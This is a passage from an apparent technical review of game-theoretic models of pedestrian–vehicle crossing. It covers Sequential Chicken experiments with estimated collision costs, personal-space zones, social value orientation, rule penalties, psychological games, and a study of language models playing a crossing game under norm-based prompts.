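Like the crossing game, this game has two pure equilibria and a mixed one. If the other player goes slow with probability *s*, the two actions are equally good when −3.5*s* − 0.5(1 − *s*) = −3(1 − *s*), which gives *s* = 2.5/6, or 42%. In the mixed equilibrium, each player expects to lose 1.75 seconds.

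When both players start four boxes away, the payoffs change. If both go slow, they lose half a second and reach the position just solved, so each gets −2.25 in total. If both go fast, they are two boxes away and a collision is certain, so each gets −3. A player who goes slow while the other goes fast must go slow once more to stay out of the crash zone, and gets −1. The same calculation gives *s* = 2/4.25, or 47%.

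The model uses the mixed equilibrium because nothing distinguishes the two players, so neither has a reason to expect priority. *Continuous Game Theory Pedestrian Modelling Method for Autonomous Vehicles* (Camara, Cosar and colleagues, 2020) describes a procedure for reaching it, which discards the asymmetric equilibria where possible, mixes the rest equally, and lets each player keep responding to the other's past play until both strategies stop changing. Once one player has yielded and the other hasn't, their positions are no longer equal, and the one in front goes first.

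Repeating the calculation further out gives these probabilities of going slow:

| Boxes from the crossing point | Collision cost 3 s | Collision cost 100 s |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0% | 11% |
| 12 | 0.4% | 41% |
| 8 | 11% | 58% |
| 6 | 27% | 61% |
| 4 | 47% | 66% |

The probability rises as the players approach, but it fluctuates between odd and even distances because the crash zone is two boxes long. At the last choice it reaches 42% and 50%. If a collision counts as 100 seconds of delay and the players start 16 boxes away, about one meeting in 240 ends in a collision.

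The collision cost mostly affects how early people begin to yield. Raising it from 3 to 100 seconds makes them first hesitate eight boxes earlier. This makes the cost hard to measure, because misplacing the start of yielding by two boxes puts the estimate off by a factor of more than two.

### From chocolates to headsets

In the first experiment, Camara, Romano and colleagues had eight pairs of people play Sequential Chicken as a board game. Each player started ten squares from the crossing and secretly chose a card marked 1 or 2, then both revealed their cards. In three games, they imagined commuting to work. In three more, the first player across won two chocolates and the second won one, but neither won any if they collided.

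The researchers fitted the model by computing the best strategies for many pairs of penalties, one for a collision and one for each turn, and looking for the pair that made the observed moves most likely. They assumed that a tenth of moves were random, because players made moves that the model rules out. Only the ratio of the two penalties seemed to matter, so the result is a collision penalty measured in turns. It was about zero in both versions. That can't be right for the chocolate games, since players lost chocolate in every collision. The model has no payoff for coming first, so the players' wish to win may well have appeared in the fit as indifference to crashing.

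Next, nine pairs played the game by walking on 0.4-metre squares marked on a floor, holding up cards about every 2 seconds. Camara, Cosar and colleagues, in *Towards pedestrian-AV interaction*, found that a collision was worth two-thirds of a turn of delay, or about 1.3 seconds, and that 11% of moves were random. They suggest that people felt safe in a laboratory, treated the game as a race, and didn't much mind bumping into each other. In the 2020 study, pairs walked freely towards each other from 6 metres apart, and the researchers later divided the movements into turns of 0.09 seconds. Tracking problems left only 14 usable games. A collision was worth about half a turn, or only 0.04 seconds.

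The researchers then moved to virtual reality, where a collision injures no one. In *Towards game theoretic AV controllers*, Camara, Dickinson and colleagues asked 11 people to cross in front of a virtual car that drove at 30 km/h, could slow to 15 km/h and never stopped. Most let it pass first. The fitted collision cost was 7.5 turns, which the researchers took as a sign that virtual reality was more realistic than the laboratory. But a turn lasted 0.02 seconds, so a collision was worth 0.15 seconds of delay, less than in the game on squares.

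The 2021 paper by Camara and colleagues reports what seem to be the same 55 crossings, but this time the fit gave a collision cost of 330 and a value of time of zero. Taken literally, these values mean that a person would accept any delay to avoid a collision. Two further experiments, one with a small vehicle in a park, gave the same values, although people crossed first in 34% of meetings in the park and about 10% of the others. The paper acknowledges that the data may not be enough to distinguish a collision cost of 330 from an infinite one.

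| Setting | Collision cost in turns | Length of a turn | Collision cost in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board game | about 0 | none | about 0 |
| Walking on squares | 0.67 | about 2 s | 1.3 |
| Walking freely | 0.5 | 0.09 s | 0.04 |
| Virtual reality, first fit | 7.5 | 0.02 s | 0.15 |
| Virtual reality, later fits | no upper limit | 0.02 s | no upper limit |

The review *Unfreezing autonomous vehicles with game theory, proxemics, and trust* reports that a collision is worth about 3 seconds of delay for the walking pairs and a near-infinite delay in virtual reality. The virtual reality figure agrees with the later fits, but the 3-second figure is hard to reconcile with either walking study. People's fear of a collision does not change thirtyfold when they stop holding up cards, so much of the variation must come from how the researchers divided up time.

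### A real vehicle at 0.2 metres per second

In *Game theoretic interactions between pedestrians and autonomous vehicles*, Soni (2024) describes rebuilding an open-source, one-passenger vehicle for experiments of this kind, with a depth camera in place of a laser scanner. In April 2026, Soni and Fox published *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, which reports an experiment in which 27 people each crossed the vehicle's path 20 times.

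The vehicle played Sequential Chicken, treating a collision as equivalent to 100 seconds of delay. It followed a fixed path and chose every half second whether to travel at its top speed of 0.2 metres per second or at half that speed. Its software had to ignore pedestrians when planning a route, which also disabled the usual obstacle detection, so a passenger held down a handle and could stop the vehicle immediately by letting go.

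To match the vehicle's pace, the pedestrians had to take small steps and put one foot on every floor tile, which made them about 3.5 times slower than usual. They were told in printed instructions that the passenger would abort the crossing if a pedestrian was in danger, and that the pedestrian would then count as "dead". Everyone had to complete 20 crossings however long it took, so hurrying saved them real time. After each crossing, the passenger moved the vehicle's starting point closer if the pedestrian had won and further away if the vehicle had, to produce as many near-ties as possible.

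Of 5,773 recorded data points, 572 involved a conflict, meaning that the two would have collided at their current speeds. The pedestrian eventually went first in 57% of these conflicts and slowed down immediately in 150 of them, or 26%. Pedestrians hardly ever yielded 4 metres from the collision point, but nearly all had yielded by the time they reached it. Soni and Fox compared this pattern with the model's predictions when a collision is treated as equivalent to a delay of between 2 and a million seconds, and 3 seconds fitted best. The predictions matched the data well between 4 metres and 1 metre from the collision point. Within 1 metre, the model predicts a yield probability near one half, whereas almost everybody yielded.

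### Why only 3 seconds?

Soni and Fox would have expected something like millions of seconds for a real collision. This vehicle could hardly hurt anyone, but that doesn't seem enough to explain people's boldness, since they kept well clear of virtual cars, which can't hurt anyone either. The difference may be that a car appearing to approach at 30 km/h is frightening even in a headset, while a real one moving at 0.2 metres per second is not.

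The emergency stop probably affected the result too. The passenger used it three times in 540 crossings, and all three pedestrians said afterwards that they had deliberately tested the passenger and would have been less aggressive without the stop. Three cases are too few to produce the result alone, but everybody had read about the stop, and some may have relied on it without triggering it.

Slow walking could also lower the fitted cost of a collision. Someone taking small steps can stop within one step, so they can wait until the last moment to yield with little risk. The model has no action for stopping, so it counts walking on as accepting a high risk of collision, which makes the fitted cost lower. The misfit below 1 metre is what one would expect if people were able to stop safely at the last moment and did so.

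The model may also understate the delay. At 0.2 metres per second, a vehicle 1.5 metres long takes 7.5 seconds to pass, but one slow turn in the model adds about half a second. The fit determines how bad a collision is relative to yielding, so if yielding really took 7.5 seconds, the same behaviour could mean that a collision is worth nearer 45 seconds of delay than 3.

Box size affects the estimate even more. Soni and Fox give the pedestrian's boxes as 0.2 metres when setting up the model but 0.5 metres when describing the floor, so 4 metres could be 20 boxes or 8. In the small version solved above, a first hesitation at 8 boxes suggests that a collision is as bad as about 3 seconds of delay, and one at 20 boxes suggests several hundred seconds. They say they tuned the boxes by hand, partly so that both players would sometimes be in the same one.

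The 3 seconds is also hard to interpret as the pedestrians' own cost because, as in the crossing game, a pedestrian's probability of yielding in the mixed equilibrium depends on the vehicle's collision cost. We can infer the pedestrian's cost from that probability only if both have the same cost and know it. Here the vehicle played as if a collision cost 100 seconds, and it yielded often enough to make a pedestrian with that cost indifferent between yielding and not yielding. A pedestrian with a lower cost who had worked out how the vehicle behaved should never have slowed down. Soni and Fox acknowledge the mismatch and suggest adapting the vehicle to the fitted value in future.

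### A penalty for coming too close

Soni and Fox's remaining explanation is that the 3 seconds measure the discomfort of a near miss. The model applies its penalty whenever both players are in the crash zone, whether or not they touch. When a pedestrian playing the 3-second strategy meets a vehicle playing the 100-second strategy, and both start 8 boxes away, they end up in the crash zone together about 5% of the time. But the vehicle hit nobody in 540 crossings, so if the fit is roughly right, the penalty must represent something much more common than a collision.

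This would suit designers of automated vehicles. A vehicle that causes discomfort worth 3 seconds of delay in one meeting out of three imposes the same average loss, 1 second per meeting, as a vehicle that causes a collision worth a million seconds in one meeting out of a million. *Unfreezing autonomous vehicles* notes that even the legal status of causing such discomfort is unclear. Fox's group has also mentioned other mild penalties, including horns and jets of water.

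Edward Hall introduced the idea of personal space zones in 1966: an intimate zone within 0.45 metres of a person, a personal zone up to 1.2 metres, a social zone up to about 3.6 metres and a public zone beyond. A game model needs a discomfort value for every distance, so Camara and Fox (2020), in *Space Invaders*, looked for a curve relating the two. They assumed that a pedestrian crosses when the discomfort of being near the car, expressed in seconds, is less than the delay from waiting for it. They tested several curves on 58 staged meetings with actors and 48 real ones filmed by drone. A hyperbola, discomfort = *a*/distance, fitted both sets best once they allowed for the number of parameters in each curve.

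If *a* were 1, the discomfort of a car 1 metre away would be equal to 1 second of delay, and that of a car 33 centimetres away to 3 seconds. A collision is a distance of zero, where the discomfort is infinite. On this view, a single collision penalty of 3 seconds is a blend of near misses at various distances. But the distances in the data were measured at the start of each meeting, when the pedestrian decides whether to go. People may wait for a close car because they dislike its closeness or because they don't want to be run over, and the curve would look the same in both cases.

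Camara and Fox also tried to derive Hall's zones from physics. Up to a certain distance, the car can no longer stop in time:

*d* = *vt* + *v*²/(2μ*g*),

where *v* is its speed, *t* the driver's reaction time, μ the grip of the tyres and *g* the acceleration due to gravity. Beyond a second distance, *v*(*t*ₚ + *w*/*v*ₚ), the pedestrian has time to react (*t*ₚ) and cross a road of width *w* at speed *v*ₚ before the car arrives. In between lies the trust zone, where only the driver can prevent a collision. For a vehicle moving at walking pace, 1.1 metres per second, the two distances are 1.16 and 3.65 metres, very close to the edges of Hall's social zone. The match depends partly on the inputs, though. Camara and Fox gave pedestrians a reaction time of 1.5 seconds, and with the driver's 1 second the outer edge would be at 3.1 metres.

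In *Modelling Proxemic Zone Shapes from Analytic and Simulated Motion Strategies* (2025), Camara and Fox extend the theory to people who must turn before they can escape, which makes the zones egg-shaped. They propose using invasion of the social zone as the mild penalty in Sequential Chicken. By the 2020 formulas, a vehicle moving at 0.2 metres per second and facing a pedestrian walking at 0.4 has a trust zone from about 0.2 to 1.3 metres. A pedestrian 1 metre from the collision point would be inside that zone if the vehicle were due there at the same time. The near-certain yielding at close range is consistent with this, but also with ordinary caution.

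### An experiment that could separate the explanations

Soni and Fox suggest giving the model separate penalties for entering personal space and for a collision. Their current data can't be used to estimate both, because the vehicle's path always crossed the pedestrian's, and coming closer always meant a greater risk of contact. Estimating both would require an experiment that varies closeness and collision risk separately.

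A vehicle on rails could do that. Suppose it is built to stop before it reaches the pedestrian's path, 30 centimetres short in some crossings and 1.5 metres short in others, and participants see this demonstrated beforehand. Contact is impossible in both conditions, so if people yield earlier to the vehicle that comes closer, they are protecting their personal space. Conversely, thick foam on the front of the original vehicle would make contact less harmful without changing how near the vehicle comes.

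The other explanations need separate tests. Participants could walk normally in some crossings and in small steps in others, in front of the same vehicle. A virtual copy of the set-up, with the vehicle moving at the same 0.2 metres per second, would show whether speed or the headset made people so cautious in the earlier studies. Any experiment with a real vehicle needs the emergency stop, but in the virtual copy half the participants could cross without it.

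## How do courtesy, rules and social pressure change the payoffs?

The payoffs so far include only a player's own delay and danger. But some drivers stop for a pedestrian when no rule obliges them to, and some pedestrians stay on the kerb of an empty road because the light is red. Modellers describe such behaviour by adding part of the other player's payoff to a player's own, subtracting a penalty for breaking a rule, or adding a bonus for courtesy in certain situations. These changes have quite different effects in the crossing game, even when they describe the same polite driver.

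### A share in the other person's delay

Psychologists study how people divide rewards between themselves and someone else, and they can express a person's preference as an angle called social value orientation. A person with the angle φ has the utility

own payoff × cos φ + other's payoff × sin φ.

At 0° only the person's own payoff counts, at 45° both count equally, and at 90° only the other's counts. At −45° the person wants to come out ahead of the other. For the driver in the crossing game, the two outcomes in which exactly one person waits then have these values:

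| Angle | Usual name | Pedestrian goes first | Driver goes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| −45° | competitive | −2.8 | 2.1 |
| 0° | individualistic | −4.0 | 0 |
| 45° | prosocial | −2.8 | −2.1 |
| 60° | (none) | −2.0 | −2.6 |
| 90° | altruistic | 0 | −3.0 |

If the driver yields, the driver loses 4 seconds and the pedestrian loses nothing, so the driver's payoff is −4 cos φ. If the driver goes first, the pedestrian loses 3 seconds and the driver's payoff is −3 sin φ. These payoffs are equal when tan φ = 4/3, so the driver prefers yielding only above about 53°. A prosocial driver at 45° would rather go first, because someone who counts both delays equally prefers a loss of 3 seconds to one of 4, whoever bears it.

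The formula assumes that losing a second is equally unpleasant for the pedestrian and the driver. If it is twice as unpleasant for the pedestrian, the threshold falls from 53° to 34°. The threshold also falls to 34° if two pedestrians are waiting, since together they lose 6 seconds. A modeller who estimates an angle from behaviour is therefore also estimating how unpleasant the pedestrian's delay is relative to the driver's.

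For angles between 0° and 90°, courtesy of this kind doesn't remove either pure equilibrium. Even a driver at 90° goes if the pedestrian is going to wait, because waiting too would delay the pedestrian by another second. In the mixed equilibrium, courtesy makes the pedestrian go less often, down from 5% of the time to 3% with a driver at 45° and 1% with a driver at 90°. An altruistic driver counts the pedestrian's injuries as well as their own, so a smaller chance of a collision is enough to make that driver indifferent between going and waiting.

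The 53° matters when the driver can act first. A driver who brakes early enough for the pedestrian to see it in effect chooses which of the two equilibria they end up in, and the table shows which one the driver prefers. Negative angles cause a different problem, because at −45° the driver prefers a collision to yielding. In a collision both players lose 99 seconds and neither ends up ahead, while yielding leaves the driver 4 seconds behind.

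### Angles estimated from traffic

Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, added social value orientation to a driving game in which each vehicle's path is a best response to the others'. They learned the drivers' reward functions from recorded human driving. As it tracks a car, their algorithm predicts the driver's path at various orientation angles and picks the angle whose prediction is closest to the real path. In their example, an automated car needs to turn left across oncoming traffic. If the oncoming driver's movements fit a prosocial angle better than a selfish one, the automated car predicts that the driver will brake and can plan its turn.

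They tested the method on 92 merges from the US-101 motorway recordings, which Wang and colleagues later used too. The errors below are mean squared errors in relative position, divided by the error of a model that predicts each driver separately.

| Prediction | Relative error |
|---|---|
| Each driver alone | 1.000 |
| Game with selfish drivers | 0.947 |
| Game with the best constant angle | 0.821 |
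| Game with an angle estimated during the merge | 0.753 |

The paper reports a 25% reduction in error, measured from the top row. The game with selfish drivers is a fairer baseline for judging what social value orientation adds, and against it the reduction is about 20%, which is still substantial for one extra number per driver. But that number is an angle that can change during the merge, so it may reflect anything that makes a driver speed up or slow down, including hurry, caution or a glance in the mirror.

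Schwarting and colleagues also found that merging drivers were more competitive than drivers already in the lane. People may become less considerate when they merge, but they also have to find a gap before their lane ends. A model that doesn't fully account for this constraint will assign a low angle to a driver who pushes in.

Separate evidence suggests that people give some weight to others on the road. In *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, Krügel and Uhl (2024) asked a representative sample in Germany how automated vehicles should manoeuvre in everyday traffic. Participants were willing to take some risk themselves to benefit other road users. However, they were answering survey questions about a vehicle's driving, which is easier than braking for a stranger when in a hurry.

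Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) move further from the psychologists' measure in *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human—AI coordination*. They calculate an angle at every moment directly from the two players' speeds, without fitting a utility function. A player who goes fast gets an angle near 0° and one who slows down gets an angle near 90°, so a pedestrian who stops out of fear is classed as altruistic.

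### Prices for breaking a rule

Rules are easier to add to a payoff matrix, because a modeller can subtract a penalty from the payoff of anyone who breaks them. Şahin, Hemesath and Boll (2022), in *Deviant Behavior of Pedestrians*, start from the economic theory of crime. In their model, a pedestrian jaywalks if the expected benefit, minus the severity of the punishment times its probability, exceeds the expected value of waiting. Punishment includes fines, shame and ridicule. Waiting may also bring a reward, such as the satisfaction of having behaved properly.

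Suppose drivers in the crossing game go 2% of the time, so the pedestrian gains 2 seconds on average by going. If a fine is as bad as a minute's delay and the chance of being caught is 5%, the expected penalty is equivalent to a 3-second delay, so the pedestrian waits. The same fine would not stop someone who gains 4 seconds by stepping out in front of a vehicle that always yields. Şahin and colleagues therefore expect social control to matter most when the two options are otherwise close in value.

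If the expected penalty is more than 4 seconds, the pedestrian waits even when the driver is certain to yield, so the equilibrium in which the pedestrian goes first disappears. Social value orientation can't remove that equilibrium. Michieli and Badia's fine for crossing in front of automated vehicles helped to remove the equivalent one for cyclists. With a penalty of 2 seconds, both pure equilibria remain. In the mixed equilibrium, the driver's probability of going falls from 4% to 2%, while the pedestrian's stays the same, as it did with hurry. Kalantari and colleagues' multiplier for going without right of way also penalizes breaking a rule, but the penalty rises as the car comes closer.

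Liu, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Game-Based Multi-Agent Decision-Making for Autonomous Vehicles*, treat the rule as a separate part of the payoff. Their vehicles meet at a junction where everyone has a stop sign and whoever arrives first should go first. Each vehicle maximises

β × safety payoff + (1 − β) × rule payoff.

Yielding always has a rule payoff of 0.5. Going has a rule payoff of 1 for a vehicle that arrived before every vehicle whose path crosses its own, and 0 for any other vehicle. The software enforces stricter rules by removing actions that break them, such as driving through a red light, before the game begins, so even a driver in a hurry can't choose them.

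In one simulation by Liu and colleagues, a vehicle with only the rule payoff arrived first, set off and hit another vehicle that had ignored the order of arrival. With the safety payoff added, it stopped in time. The rule payoff depends on who arrived first, not on what the other driver is doing, so a vehicle with only this payoff goes first even when the other driver won't give way. The researchers designed these payoffs to control automated vehicles and tested them only in simulation, so β doesn't measure how much human drivers care about rules.

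### Courtesy that depends on the situation

A shared space is a street design without separate lanes or priority rules, so road users have to settle among themselves who goes first. *Modeling Interactions of Multimodal Road Users in Shared Spaces* (Johora and Müller, 2021) models a car driver who decides first and a pedestrian who responds. The driver can continue or slow down, and the pedestrian can continue, slow down or walk round behind the car. Before any adjustment for courtesy, the payoffs are −100 for a collision, 2 for continuing unhindered, 1 for a pedestrian who walks round behind a moving car, and 0 for slowing down.

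With these payoffs alone, the driver never slows down. If the driver continues, the pedestrian's best response is to walk round the car, and the driver gets 2. If the driver slows down, the pedestrian continues and the driver gets 0. The driver will therefore slow down only if courtesy terms make slowing down more attractive by at least 2.

Johora and Müller let these terms depend on yes-or-no questions that an observer could mostly answer from a video. For the driver, the questions are:

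- Is the other person moving more slowly than normal?
- Is the driver dealing with fewer than two conflicts at the moment?
- Has the driver given way fewer than three times already?
- Is the driver following another car?
- Does the pedestrian belong to a group?

The question about having given way before is an attempt to capture patience, or a sense of having done one's share. In the simulation, however, the number of times a driver has given way is random, so it doesn't reflect what the driver actually did. Johora and Müller simulated 117 conflicts from a shared space in Hamburg and judged that the results matched the observed behaviour well. But they didn't publish the weights, because they had too few real interactions to determine them reliably. It is also unclear whether weights from one country would work in another.

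A bonus for courtesy can produce different behaviour from a concern for the other person. Suppose the driver in the crossing game gets satisfaction worth 6 seconds from waiting for someone. Waiting is then better than going whatever the pedestrian does, because it's worth 2 if the pedestrian goes and 1 if the pedestrian waits, while going is worth at most 0. If the pedestrian stops and clearly won't move, this driver keeps waiting, as some real drivers do, whereas the altruist at 90° would drive off at once to save the pedestrian a second.

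### Queues, horns and companions

Other people can change a player's payoffs without playing the game. The effect of a car waiting behind the driver depends on how the model represents courtesy. If that car also loses 4 seconds whenever the driver yields, a driver who gives all other people's delays the same weight will never yield to a single pedestrian, at any angle from 0° to 90°. This is because yielding delays other people by 4 seconds in total, while going delays them by only 3. A considerate driver with a car waiting behind may therefore look selfish to the pedestrian.

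Social pressure in the narrower sense is the driver's dislike of being hooted or glared at. A modeller could subtract, say, 2 seconds from the driver's payoff for waiting. Both pure equilibria remain, but the pedestrian's probability of going in the mixed equilibrium rises from 5% to 7%, even though only the driver's payoff has changed.

The sixth question in Johora and Müller's model is whether another car is following the driver's. In their formulas, the answer affects only the pedestrian's payoff for walking round behind the car, presumably because another car is now there, so it doesn't represent pressure on the driver. Liu and colleagues' model adds a reward for going if the vehicle that blocks your path must itself wait for someone else. That isn't pressure either, since the third party only makes the path more likely to be clear.

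None of the fitted models described so far has a payoff term for a queue, a horn or a companion. That includes Kalantari's crossing model, Lian and colleagues' left turns, Wang and colleagues' merges and Soni and Fox's chicken game. Researchers have measured some of the behaviour such a term would have to explain. Şahin and colleagues cite two studies, one of which involved automated vehicles, in which pedestrians were more likely to cross once others had started.

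In their own experiment, 36 people delivered pizzas in virtual reality and earned a small payment for crossing the street. Each participant could jaywalk through a gap in traffic or wait for a safe and legal chance to cross. The vehicle at the end of the gap was either automated or driven by a person. The experiment also varied the urgency of the delivery and the people nearby, who might set a bad example, encourage conformity by their presence or represent the law. People jaywalked more in front of automated vehicles, largely because the risk was lower and not because the vehicle was automated. Social control, especially traffic rules and enforcement, reduced jaywalking for both kinds of vehicle.

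These results show that onlookers matter, but a change in how often people cross doesn't determine whether a model's payoffs or its beliefs should change. Suppose a pedestrian believes that drivers go 5% of the time, which makes crossing worse than waiting by 1 second. Then a companion steps out. The pedestrian may dislike being left behind, a social pressure that belongs in the payoffs and makes waiting worse by 3 seconds. Or they may conclude that the companion has seen the driver slow down, which is information that belongs in the beliefs and lowers their estimate from 5% to 2%. In both cases, crossing becomes better than waiting by 2 seconds.

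### When expectations are part of the payoff

Some social feelings don't fit into an ordinary payoff matrix. A driver may feel worse about driving past a pedestrian who clearly expected them to stop than about passing one who didn't, even though the actions are the same. In 1989 John Geanakoplos, David Pearce and Ennio Stacchetti proposed psychological games, in which a player's utility can depend on the players' beliefs as well as their actions.

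The relevant beliefs can have several layers. A first-order belief is what the driver thinks the pedestrian will do. A second-order belief is what the driver thinks the pedestrian thinks the driver will do, and guilt about disappointing someone needs this second layer. In a psychological Nash equilibrium, two conditions hold:

- Everyone's beliefs, at every layer, match the strategies that people actually play.
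- Given those beliefs, nobody can gain by changing their strategy alone.

The beliefs stay fixed while a player considers changing their action. A driver who is considering driving on can't assume that the pedestrian will have expected them to.

Suppose that a driver who passes a waiting pedestrian feels guilt equivalent to a 6-second delay, multiplied by the probability with which the pedestrian expected the driver to stop. Where everyone expects drivers to stop, the penalty for driving past is 6 seconds and the penalty for waiting is 4 or 5, so the driver stops even if the pedestrian hesitates. Where nobody expects it, driving past carries no penalty, so the same driver doesn't stop. The expectation is therefore correct in both places, even though the driver's conscience is the same.

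Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues (2024), in *Expectation vs. Reality*, extended a program for checking games so that it could find such equilibria, and applied it to a pedestrian crossing where the car has right of way. Write *c* and *w* for the probabilities that the pedestrian crosses and waits, and *s* and *k* for the probabilities that the driver slows and keeps going. With the pedestrian's payoff first, their matrix is:

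| | Driver keeps going | Driver slows |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crosses | 1 − *k* − μ*c*, 1 − *c* | 1 + *s* − μ*c*, 1 + *c* |
| Pedestrian waits | 1 + *k*, 1 + *w* | 1 − *s*, 1 − *w* |

The term μ*c* stands for the pedestrian's fear of a penalty for jaywalking, and it grows with the pedestrian's probability of crossing. Slowing gives the driver an expected payoff of *w*(1 − *w*) + *c*(1 + *c*), which simplifies to 2*c*, and keeping going gives 2*w*. Crossing gives the pedestrian 2*s* − μ*c*, and waiting gives 2*k*.

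In one equilibrium, which exists for every μ, the driver keeps going, the pedestrian waits, and each gets 2. There is also a mixed equilibrium. The driver is indifferent when the pedestrian crosses half the time, and the pedestrian is indifferent when the driver slows with probability *s* = 1/2 + μ/8, which is 3/4 for μ = 2. Greater fear again leaves the pedestrian's behaviour unchanged and makes the driver slow more often, until μ passes 4 and *s* would exceed 1. For μ = 5, only the equilibrium in which the pedestrian waits remains.

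Kwiatkowska and colleagues chose these payoffs rather than fitting them to observed behaviour. The payoffs are also a poor basis for predicting what happens on real streets. In the mixed equilibrium for μ = 2, one meeting in eight ends with the pedestrian crossing in front of a car that keeps going. In the crossing game, both players go in only one meeting in 500. The rates differ because the psychological version doesn't assign a large negative payoff to a collision.

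Most of the expectation terms are also unnecessary here. The same expected payoffs result from an ordinary matrix that gives both players 2 when exactly one of them goes and 0 otherwise, with the fear of a penalty subtracted separately. The two versions give different payoffs when a player is surprised, but in equilibrium players correctly predict how often each outcome occurs, so this difference does not affect the model's predictions.

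The fear term can produce behaviour that an ordinary fixed penalty would not. Take μ = 3 and suppose the driver is certain to slow. A pedestrian who was sure to cross would lose 3 through fear and gain only 2, so they would rather wait. But if they were sure to wait, they would feel no fear and would rather cross. In equilibrium, they cross two-thirds of the time, whereas a fixed penalty of 3 would make them wait every time. It's not obvious, though, why the fear of being caught on one occasion should be proportional to how likely the person was to cross.

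A better use of psychological games may be reciprocity. The same paper studies a game in which one player proposes a division of 10 units, either 5 each or 9 for themselves and 1 for the other, and the other accepts or rejects it. Each player's utility is their material payoff plus

θ × own kindness × other's kindness,

where kindness is positive if someone gives the other more than a middling payoff, and negative if less. When both players have θ = 0, the greedy proposal is an equilibrium and the other player accepts it. When both have θ = 1, the proposer offers an equal split. On the road, such a term could describe a driver who lets someone in after being let in themselves. The product is also positive when both are unkind, so it could describe punitive drivers too.

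### An experiment with people and language models

In an experiment published in July 2026, Yang and colleagues tested whether an artificial player does better when it follows human norms. They first had 96 adults play an on-screen crossing game. One player controlled a pedestrian and the other a car, on straight paths that crossed. Each could speed up or slow down with two keys. Both started a round with 50 points and lost nearly 17 for each second spent changing speed, up to 50. The first to cross won another 50. After a collision, the car's player scored −100 and the pedestrian's −150.

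Participants came in groups of three and played against each other and a simple robot without knowing who the opponent was, so they could not build up a relationship. The researchers varied starting positions and speeds to give one side an advantage, and recorded 3,456 rounds between people. They then compared rounds with high combined scores against rounds with low scores or collisions, and found three differences:

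- In good rounds it soon became clear who would go first.
- One player went fast while the other held back, so that the two social value orientation angles added up to about 90°.
- The player with the better starting position or speed usually went first.

Yang and colleagues call the second of these value alignment, but by their formula it concerns only current speeds. The tangent of each player's angle is *e* raised to the power of

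other's average speed so far − own average speed so far − *d*,

where *d* is how far the player's current speed is above the average of all players. (The calculation doubles the pedestrian's speeds to make them comparable with the car's.) Two angles add up to 90° when their tangents multiply to 1. In the product the average speeds cancel, which leaves *e* to the power of −(*d*₁ + *d*₂). The sum is therefore 90° whenever one player is as far above the usual speed as the other is below it. No one's concern for anyone else enters the calculation.

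Next, the researchers gave five small, fast language models the same situations with four different prompts. The basic prompt described the game and told the model to maximise its own score. The second also asked it to predict the opponent's next move, and the third told it to prioritise avoiding collisions over winning. The fourth, the norm prompt, supplied the angles and a measure of uncertainty about the outcome. It told the model to act decisively in a deadlock, speed up if both players were holding back, slow down if both were rushing, and respect whoever had the advantage.

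In this test, the models took over from a human player for 2 seconds at 6,924 points in the recorded rounds, while the opponent followed the recording. With the basic prompt, three of the five models had a higher estimated chance of collision than the human players but were no more likely to go first. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, for instance, held its speed in about two-thirds of situations, compared with one-third for the human players. With the norm prompt, the same three models had a lower estimated chance of collision than the human players and went first about as often.

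The language models were too slow to play live, so the researchers trained small neural networks to imitate DeepSeek-V4-Flash under each prompt. Another 24 people then played 72 rounds each against these networks, believing they might be facing one another. The network with norms and its human partner had a combined score nearly four times that of the basic network and its partner, and 43% above that of two people playing together. People also scored more against the network with norms than against any other network, 68 points on average.

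A network can outscore human pairs without norms, however. Norms added only 12% to the combined score of the network trained on the fearful prompt. Given the norm network's lead over human pairs, the fearful network must have scored about 28% above them. Avoiding collisions accounts for much of the score, because a pair loses 250 points in a collision and can gain nearly 150 in a smooth round.

### Taste for a norm, or expectation of one?

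A norm can enter a model as a payoff, so that a player dislikes breaking it, or as an expectation, so that a player follows it because the other player probably will too. The second description fits this experiment better, because the norm prompt left both the score and the instruction to maximise it unchanged. The prompt mostly added advice on recognising who should go first.

The strongest evidence comes from rounds in which each network played a copy of itself, where networks without the advice about advantage consistently scored lower. Two identical players with the same concern for each other have no way of deciding who should yield, and may both wait or both go. An agreed sign, such as who is closer to the crossing, solves this even for selfish players and without changing the payoffs, because once both expect the closer player to go, neither gains by doing otherwise.

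The human rounds support the same conclusion. From equal starting conditions, the car went first more often than the pedestrian, whereas a mixed equilibrium predicts the opposite if we reduce the task to a single choice between going and waiting. With 100 points for going alone and 50 for waiting, the pedestrian would go with probability 25% and the car with probability 20%, because the pedestrian's heavier penalty makes the car hold back. The players may have expected whoever had less to lose to go first, or they may have carried over a habit of giving way to cars on the street.

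But Yang and colleagues also trained agents with norms in the reward itself, and these did about as well as the network with the norm prompt. The reward subtracted points for lasting uncertainty and for angles that didn't add up to 90°, and added points for improving the combined score. During training, the estimated chance of a collision settled at about 5%, compared with 15% for agents rewarded only for the task. However, the agents with norms also had twice the direct penalty for collision risk (0.030 instead of 0.015), so part of the difference may be due to caution. Apart from the one for the combined score, the added terms reward agreement about who goes first, regardless of who that is. They work as a way to train agents to learn a convention, but that isn't evidence that people feel such rewards.

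Expectations can also sustain more than one norm at a time. In *Bayesian Game-Theoretic Modeling of Pedestrian-Autonomous Vehicle Interaction*, Yoo and Slavkovik consider a road where some automated vehicles put pedestrians first and others put their passengers first. If enough vehicles put pedestrians first (at least 96%, given the losses in the crossing game), there are two stable outcomes. Pedestrians may wait for all vehicles, or they may go and rely on most vehicles to stop. Yoo and Slavkovik describe these outcomes as coexisting social norms and suggest that local expectations, infrastructure and culture determine which one occurs. Their payoffs are illustrative, but the result depends only on the ranking of outcomes and a sufficient share of yielding vehicles.

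Whether a fitted courtesy term can be used elsewhere depends on why the drivers yielded. A driver who prefers to yield will keep doing so after moving to a city where nobody stops, but one who yielded because pedestrians stepped out confidently will probably drive on there, because pedestrians wait on the kerb.

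## Is inattention a preference, a belief or a failure to perceive?

A driver reading a message fails to stop for a pedestrian who has stepped off the kerb. On a recording, this driver looks much like one who saw the pedestrian and drove on. Modellers have represented such a driver in four ways. The driver may give less weight to avoiding collisions, may be bad at telling better actions from worse ones, may belong to a type that other people can't identify in advance, or may not have looked. Each version can reproduce the failure to stop, but each implies a different way to prevent it.

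### A driver who minds collisions less

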